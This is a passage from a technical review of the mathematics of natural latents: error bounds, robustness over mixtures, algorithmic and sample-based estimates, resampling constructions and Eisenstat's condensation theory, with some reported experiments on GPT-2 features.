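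Wentworth called the bound "mediocre" because of the factor that grows with n, and expected that the ignored term would usually be much larger than the quantity of interest. For the cable, the bound is 150 bits. Direct calculation shows that the true value is almost zero when the average is taken over Alice's distribution. With P and Q swapped, it is about 102 bits, in line with the post's estimate.

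This bound is proportional to the divergence, but it limits a different quantity, namely how far the agents disagree about what a value means. It does not constrain how often they expect that value or how informative their latents are.

It also doesn't guarantee that the redrawn latents are natural. The post assumes that redrawing always gives a latent about as good as the best one available, but the variation is an exception. Alice's bound there is only 0.12 bits, but when she redraws one string given the other, she copies the other string only once in a thousand times. So even when the cable works, X′ almost always differs from the shared string. Her redrawn latent leaves about 998 of the 1000 bits of dependence unexplained, although a latent with errors of 0.011 bits exists.

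### Latents that survive a change of weights

*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (August 2024) studies a single latent that works under several distributions, instead of comparing two agents' latents. It was motivated by the question of what makes the redness of a marker the same thing as the redness of a car.

The setting is a mixture P = Σ αj Pj of several distributions over the same observables, with weights αj that add up to one. The latent is a fixed rule P(Λ|X), which stays the same when the weights change. The post gives two versions of the theorem:

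- If the latent is natural to within ε for every choice of weights, it is natural to within ε for each component. This is immediate, because one choice gives a single component all the weight.
- If the latent is natural to within ε at one choice of weights, and a small change in the weights doesn't change the error to first order, then each error under component j is at most ε/αj.

For redundancy, the second bound holds even without the condition about small changes. A mixture's redundancy error is at least the weighted average of its components' errors, so no component's error can exceed ε/αj. The cable example nearly reaches this limit. Alice's latent X1 has a redundancy error of about a billionth of a bit under P. Dividing that error by the broken cable's weight of 2⁻⁵⁰ gives a bound of 1,000,051 bits, and the actual error for a broken cable is 1,000,000 bits.

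For mediation, the second version is false as stated. Suppose one cable copies a single random bit and another inverts it, and each has a weight of one half. The output is independent of the input, so a constant latent has no error of any kind. Since its mediation error is at the minimum, a small change in the weights has no first-order effect on that error. But under either cable alone, the input determines the output, so the mediation error is a full bit, while the theorem's bound is zero. The mistake in the published proof comes just after it applies Jensen's inequality, where it replaces an average under one component with averages under each component.

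When the variables have finitely many values, the result can be recovered under a stronger condition, which is that the error stays constant over a range of weights around the chosen ones. The error must then be the same for all weights, so the first version applies.

A reader of *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* illustrated the theorem with a trading firm that averages several models of stock prices. If a latent for "market factors" stays natural however the firm weights its models, then every model must take those factors into account. If one model just output random prices, the latent would not stay natural under every weighting. One of the post's writers confirmed this reading. The reading is safe if the firm tests all the weightings, but not if it tests only small changes around its current one.

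For the million-bit cable, the latent from the variation passes the full test. It is the shared string if the two strings match and a blank otherwise. If the working cable has weight w, each redundancy error is h(w), which is at most one bit, and the mediation error is practically zero. Under Alice's original distribution, this latent is nearly equivalent to X1. Under Bob's, it is nearly always blank, so it is equivalent to his constant. The agents can therefore share one rule while disagreeing about how often it gives a blank. A reader of the June post had similarly suggested that a realistic agent would keep a separate latent for each hypothesis and a probability distribution over them. Whether other pairs of nearby distributions also have a latent that passes the full test is an open question.

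### Replacing distributions with data

Wentworth prefers to avoid the problem by leaving the agents' distributions out of the theory. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* restates the theory for Solomonoff inductors, idealized agents that predict by considering every possible program and giving more weight to shorter ones. The observables are now particular strings of data, x1 to xn. The theory replaces entropy with Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs x.

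A latent is a string that a fixed computer can combine with a separate string of extra detail for each observable. The conditions become:

- **Mediation:** Λ and all the strings of detail together are within ε bits of the shortest set that reproduces all the data.
- **Redundancy:** for each xi, Λ′ and one string of detail are within ε′ bits of the shortest pair that reproduces xi.

The conclusion is K(Λ′|Λ) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(x)), so a short program can compute Λ′ from Λ. The proof follows that of the deterministic theorem almost step by step, but steps that add no error for entropies, such as rerooting a chain, add a logarithmic term here.

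The theorem assumes that both agents have the same strings, use the same computer and find nearly the shortest descriptions. The assumption about the computer is the easiest to relax. If one agent's computer needs 50 extra bits to simulate the other's, those bits are added to ε and ε′, so a difference in the agents' starting assumptions adds only its own size to the errors. Tiny mixtures rule out such a bound for distributions.

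The cable example shows why this works. If the two strings match, describing the string once saves a million bits, so even an agent that needs 50 extra bits to express "the output copies the input" will use that description. If the strings don't match, neither agent gains anything by looking for a shared part. The data therefore determine whether the agents use a shared description, and their prior doubts add at most 50 bits to its length.

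A reader objected that the algorithmic version hardly avoids the agreement condition, because both agents must still observe the same data. The objection is right about the result's scope, since the result covers agents with different prior assumptions but not agents who have observed different data.

The result also gives no usable numbers. The post doesn't specify the constant in its O notation, and a reader asked what that constant could depend on. For million-bit strings, the logarithmic term alone is about 20 bits before multiplying by the constant. Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable, so no agent can verify that its descriptions are nearly the shortest. A later reviewer welcomed the result but noted that the post contained no rigorous example of such a latent. The reviewer proposed one, in which a fixed program processes long random inputs and serves as the latent for its outputs,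 but didn't prove that it works.

The exact results for Gaussian variables don't fill the gap either. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) derives the smallest possible redundancy error for each level of mediation error when the observables are jointly Gaussian. According to a footnote, the hardest remaining cases of the stochastic-to-deterministic conjecture are in "tiny-mixtures territory", where Gaussian methods don't apply. The August 2026 theorem has since covered those cases for finite observables, but only for agents who share one distribution.

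## Whether the bounds are small enough to use on real models

The algorithmic version of the theory gives no usable numbers, so a numerical guarantee for a real model has to come from the theorems for agents who share one distribution. For such agents, the deterministic theorem gives the bound H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_med + r1 + r2. Since H(Λ′|Λ) cannot exceed H(Λ′), this bound is informative only if the sum of the three errors is well below H(Λ′).

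### An error budget for one bit

Suppose Alice and Bob both model photographs, and X1 and X2 are the left and right halves. Alice's Λ′ records whether the photograph shows a dog, and half of the photographs do, so Λ′ has one bit of entropy. She wants Bob's latent Λ to leave at most 0.1 bits of uncertainty about Λ′, so if the three errors are equal, each can be at most 0.033 bits. The error rate of the best guess is at most half the conditional entropy in bits, so someone who knows Λ can guess whether the photograph shows a dog and be wrong at most 5% of the time, compared with 50% for a blind guess.

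The conditions are stricter than that result. For a yes-or-no variable, a conditional entropy of 0.033 bits means an error rate between 0.35%, if the doubt is spread evenly across the photographs, and 1.7%, if one photograph in thirty leaves the answer at 50/50 and the rest settle it. So each half must reveal the dog with at least 98.3% accuracy to guarantee 95% accuracy from Bob's latent. A few photographs with the whole dog on one side would exceed the 0.033-bit limit.

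The mediation allowance is also small. If, once Λ is known, the two halves are related only through one yes-or-no feature in each, 0.033 bits lets those features agree 61% of the time instead of 50%. With a hundred independent pairs of such features, each pair can agree only 51% of the time. The two halves of a photograph also share lighting, weather and camera settings, so a latent that records only the dog would exceed the allowance many times over.

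However, the mediation error in the bound is that of Bob's latent, which can be much richer than Alice's. If Bob also records the lighting and the rest, Alice's one bit can still be nearly a function of his latent. Translation in the other direction fails because her bit doesn't mediate. The result means little if Bob's latent is too rich. A whole neural network layer that preserves nearly all of the input mediates almost perfectly, but no theorem is needed to show that it determines the dog bit.

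### Rare concepts, large concepts and chains

A fixed target of 0.1 bits doesn't suit every concept. If only 1% of photographs show a dog, Λ′ has 0.081 bits of entropy, so a bound of 0.1 bits rules out nothing. To preserve 90% of the information, the three errors can average at most 0.0027 bits.

For a concept made of twenty independent yes-or-no features, a bound of 2 bits also preserves 90% of the information, but it guarantees little about any one feature. If a single coin toss decides whether to reverse all twenty answers, only one bit is lost. If Alice wants the whole combination to be right 95% of the time, she can again allow only 0.1 bits in total, or about 0.0017 bits of redundancy error per feature and observable. She can do better by applying the theorem to each feature separately, which allows 0.1 bits for each one, although Bob's full mediation error counts toward every feature's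 limit.

The error budget can be much smaller still, depending on the theorem. The direct bound for 1000 weakly redundant observables allows only 0.00005 bits per error. The bound that starts from a stochastic latent, with the proved constant of 96, allows about 0.001 bits for all three errors together.

When translations are chained, the bounds on their losses add, because H(Λ3|Λ1) ≤ H(Λ2|Λ1) + H(Λ3|Λ2). Five translations at 0.1 bits each give a bound of half a bit, which guarantees only that the error rate is at most 25%. But if every latent in the chain is natural over the same two observables, the theorem applies directly to the first and last, so the intermediate steps don't loosen the bound. Losses accumulate only when the observables change along the chain, for example when Alice and Bob share photographs but Bob and Carol share sound recordings.

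### Estimating the errors from samples

All of this assumes that the errors are known. In practice, someone has to estimate them from data, and the obvious method is biased. The plug-in estimate of entropy replaces each probability with the observed frequency. For a variable with K possible values and N samples, its average is approximately

H − (K − 1) / (2N ln 2).

The estimate is too low because a finite sample looks less varied than its source. With 1001 equally likely values and 10,000 samples, the bias is 0.072 bits, more than twice the allowance for one error. Reducing the bias to a tenth of the allowance takes about 216,000 samples.

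Mediation and redundancy errors are differences between entropies. When these entropies are estimated from samples, their biases don't cancel, because combinations of variables have far more possible values than single variables do. Suppose X1 and X2 each have 100 values and are exactly independent given a one-bit Λ. The true mediation error is zero, but the plug-in estimate from 100,000 samples averages about 0.14 bits.

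Plug-in estimates of the redundancy error, by contrast, are biased low. Suppose X1 has 1000 values, each seen ten times, and Λ′ differs from the value predicted from X1 0.35% of the time. The true H(Λ′|X1) is 0.034 bits, but the plug-in estimate averages 0.016, because for most values of X1 all ten samples match the prediction. The usual correction, which sets K to the number of Λ′ values seen with each value of X1, raises the average only to 0.019.

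The plug-in estimates of both errors become meaningless when the observables are detailed. If no two of 50,000 photographs share a left half or a right half, each left half appears with only one value of Λ′, so the estimated redundancy error is zero even if Λ′ is a coin toss. For a fair one-bit Λ, the estimated mediation error is about 14.6 bits, whatever the true error is.

A classifier gives a much better estimate of redundancy. Alice can train one to predict Λ′ from X1 and measure its average log loss on new photographs, where the loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct answer. Apart from sampling noise, this average can't be lower than H(Λ′|X1), so a poor classifier only makes the estimate too conservative.

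The mediation error is the harder of the two to certify because it has no equally simple upper bound. It depends on how much X1 helps to predict X2 once Λ is known, and a predictor that does no better with X1 may have failed to use information that X1 contains.

An identity in *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* avoids part of this difficulty. For two observables and a latent that is a function of them, the errors are

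ε_med = I(X1;X2) + H(Λ) − I(X1;Λ) − I(X2;Λ)

r1 + r2 = 2H(Λ) − I(X1;Λ) − I(X2;Λ).

Among latents with the same entropy, the one that shares the most information with the two observables minimizes both errors. Ranking these latents therefore requires only measuring how well each observable predicts them. Whether the best latent is good enough still depends on I(X1;X2), which is hard to estimate for photographs.

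Continuous activations add another difficulty. A neural network's internal values are real numbers, so nearly every sample is unique, and any entropy depends on how the researcher rounds them. Halving the spacing of the rounding grid adds about one bit of entropy per dimension, and the language model GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions at each position in the text. Even with only two bins per dimension, 20 dimensions have about a million combinations. Rounding also has a drawback even with unlimited data, as the example of the coin's bias showed.

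### Ruling out a good latent

*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* constructs a latent whose errors are at most a fixed multiple of the best possible ones. If the constructed latent's errors are large enough, a researcher who has found only poor latents can conclude that no good one exists.

The latent is X′ from the previous section, which contains a fresh draw of each observable given all the others. If the observables share a natural latent, all but one of them nearly determine that latent, so each redraw preserves the shared part and replaces the private noise. For X′, the strong redundancy error also limits the mediation error between each observable and the rest, so the strong redundancy error alone is enough to judge X′.

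The proof covers three observables and compares X′ with any latent Λ whose errors are ε_med and ε_red, in the stochastic and strong sense:

1. Any observable nearly mediates between the other two. For example, I(X2;X3|X1) ≤ I(X2;Λ|X1) + I(X2;X3|X1,Λ) ≤ ε_red + ε_med.
2. Leaving out one observable therefore loses little information about X′, at most 2(ε_med + ε_red).
3. X′ is thus weakly redundant, and the 2023 uniqueness theorem gives I(X′;X|Λ) ≤ 9ε_med + 6ε_red.
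4. Each observable nearly suffices for Λ, and Λ nearly suffices for X′. This adds one more ε_red, so the strong redundancy error of X′ is at most 9ε_med + 7ε_red.

The proof doesn't use the refuted lemma from *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, and each step holds by the chain rule for mutual information. Bounding the information in each redrawn observable separately also gives a better constant, with a total of at most 5(ε_med + ε_red).

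The difference matters for the one-bit budget. Suppose X′ has a strong redundancy error of 0.5 bits. With the published constants, this rules out only latents whose errors are both below 0.031 bits, so a latent that just meets the 0.033-bit allowance could still exist. With the constant of 5, it rules out every latent whose errors are both below 0.05 bits, including any that meets the allowance.

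The smoke-alarm counterexample to the 2025 lemma rules out the post's hope that a proof for two observables would improve the constants. Redrawing X1 given X2 is the same redraw that failed there, so the error of X′ can be arbitrarily many times the original latent's error. A third observable prevents this.

The constants must also grow with the number of observables. In the earlier parity example, where a machine with n displays is on with probability p, the on/off state has a mediation error of p and no strong redundancy error. Redrawing any display from the others reproduces it exactly, so X′ equals X and has a strong redundancy error of (n−2)p, which exceeds 9p when n is at least 12. The chain-rule argument gives a valid constant of n+2 for both errors.

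The post nevertheless applies the constants 9 and 7 to its example of 24 noisy measurements of one quantity. X′ has a strong redundancy error of 2.131 bits, slightly below the true quantity's 2.139 bits, and a mediation error of 0.001 bits. The post concludes that no latent has 9ε_med + 7ε_red below 2.13 bits. This is true, but the theorem for three observables doesn't prove it.

Step 1 of the proof leads to a simpler and stronger test that doesn't need X′. If we condition on one measurement, X1, and split the other 23 into groups B and C, the same argument gives I(B;C|X1) ≤ ε_med + ε_red for every latent. With groups of 11 and 12, I(B;C|X1) is 1.21 bits, so ε_med + ε_red must be at least that large. The table compares what each argument excludes.

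| Argument | Excludes any latent with | If the two errors are equal, each is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Constants 9 and 7, not proved for 24 observables | 9ε_med + 7ε_red < 2.13 | 0.13 bits |
| Constant n+2 = 26 | ε_med + ε_red < 0.08 | 0.04 bits |
| Conditional information between two groups | ε_med + ε_red < 1.21 | 0.61 bits |

X′ is still useful when a researcher wants an actual latent, not just a limit on how good one can be. One of the post's writers told a reader that ruling out better latents was "a somewhat atypical use case", mainly relevant to designing toy environments with known latents for training a system.

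### Grouping, and the lack of measurements

Wentworth and Lorell expect that grouping many observables into a few large ones will improve the bounds. This works when a concept is much coarser than the data. For example, the majority result of the coin flips meets the 0.1-bit budget once each batch has about 340 flips.

Grouping eventually stops helping if the concept is as fine-grained as the data allow. Dividing the 24 measurements into two groups of 12 reduces the strong redundancy error of the underlying quantity from 2.14 to 0.49 bits, but larger groups would leave it at about half a bit. Adding observables to a group can also raise the mediation error but never lower it. For example, a large piece of a photograph reveals the dog more reliably than a small one, but it also shares more of the background with other pieces.

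Wentworth and Lorell's numerical examples use coins and normally distributed measurements, where the true latent mediates exactly. No published work appears to have measured both errors for a latent in a trained network or a real dataset. In the comments on *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, a reader asked how to find the natural latents in Llama, Meta's language model. One of the writers expected researchers to typically find an internal signal by some other method and then check whether it meets the conditions. The reader then asked whether the check would use statistical tests or the model's internal mechanism, and was told that this was "a big open question". So the case for grouping is sound for suitable concepts, but nobody has shown how many concepts in real models are suitable.

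*Diffused Redundancy in Pretrained Representations* (2023) provides the nearest evidence on redundancy. It found that a large enough random subset of a layer's neurons performs as well as the whole layer on downstream tasks. If two such subsets are the observables, each contains most of the information needed to predict the task's labels. That resembles the redundancy condition, but accuracy doesn't determine the conditional entropy. The result also doesn't show whether the labels mediate between the subsets, and two large subsets of one layer probably share far more information than the labels.

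### How condensation handles approximation

Condensation, an alternative theory by Sam Eisenstat, replaces the single latent with many. Each latent has a scope, which is the set of observables it is about. To answer a question about some observables, an agent reads every latent whose scope overlaps them. The error for that question is the sum of these latents' entropies, each conditional on the latents with wider scope, minus the entropy of the observables.

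For two observables, these errors are nearly the same as before. If Λ has scope {1,2} and X1 and X2 are stored at their own scopes, answering a question about X1 takes H(Λ) + H(X1|Λ) bits, so its error is H(Λ|X1), the deterministic redundancy error. The error for a question about both is ε_med + H(Λ|X1,X2), the mediation error plus the noise in Λ. Condensation therefore doesn't make two-observable problems easier, but it allows concepts that concern only some of the observables.

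Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary Condensation*, computed a score based on this idea for trained networks. The main data were 50,000 eight-word openings of children's stories, which Kirchner ran through a small transformer and GPT-2 small. Three methods extracted features from the activations at the last word:

- a sparse autoencoder, which looks for directions that are active only occasionally
- principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation
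- random directions, as a control.

Kirchner turned each feature into a yes-or-no variable, gave it a scope based on which words it was correlated with, and compared the number of bits this required with the number needed to store every word separately. The sparse autoencoder scored best on the stories. On artificial data with seven planted concepts, it achieved 86% of the best possible reduction. On random windows of web text, every method came within about 0.1 bits of storing the words separately, perhaps because a word's position in a random window has little to do with its meaning.

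Principal component analysis did better than a sparse autoencoder on a task where the sixth word repeats the first, which is chosen from a pool of 50 words. The repeated word is an exact natural latent of the two positions, with 5.6 bits of entropy. The sparse autoencoder's top four features each fired for a single word, about 2% of the time, so together they could carry only 0.56 bits. The top four principal component features each fired for about 20% of the pool and could together carry up to 2.9 bits. So even when an exact natural latent exists, the features a researcher extracts may capture only a small part of it.

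These experiments rank ways of extracting features, but they don't test whether two good representations contain the same concepts. Kirchner called this the biggest gap and proposed training two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and comparing their top concepts.

Eisenstat (2026), in *Research Directions in Condensation*, explains how the errors add up in condensation's approximate uniqueness theorem. The theorem bounds the uncertainty about a group of latents in one model, given a suitable group in the other. The bound includes a conditional entropy for each latent that the second group must exclude, plus terms for any failure of the latents' independence structure. It therefore grows with the number of latents, much as the bound in the 2023 theorem grows with the number of observables. With 50 latents to exclude and 0.01 bits for each, the entropy terms alone add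 up to half a bit.

Eisenstat's main set of conditions limits the number of latents and uses one ε for all the small quantities, although the theorem needs only some of them to be small. The conditions match latents one to one only if the latents' scopes are sufficiently different. Otherwise, each latent in one model is nearly determined by a small set of latents in the other. A random walk shows why this weaker result may be the right one. Alice and Bob might each summarize the walk by recording its position, but at different times. None of Alice's records would match one of Bob's, but a few of Bob's together can give a good idea of each of hers.

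Photographs may not satisfy even these conditions. In a picture of a tree, one latent might describe the tree's overall position and shape, and another the details of a branch. An observer who sees no part of the branch may not know the tree's shape well, so recovering the tree latent requires points spread across the whole tree. But separating the two latents requires that the tree latent be recoverable without the branch. Both requirements can be met if the branch is tiny compared with the tree, but Eisenstat has no satisfactory theorem for branches of intermediate size.
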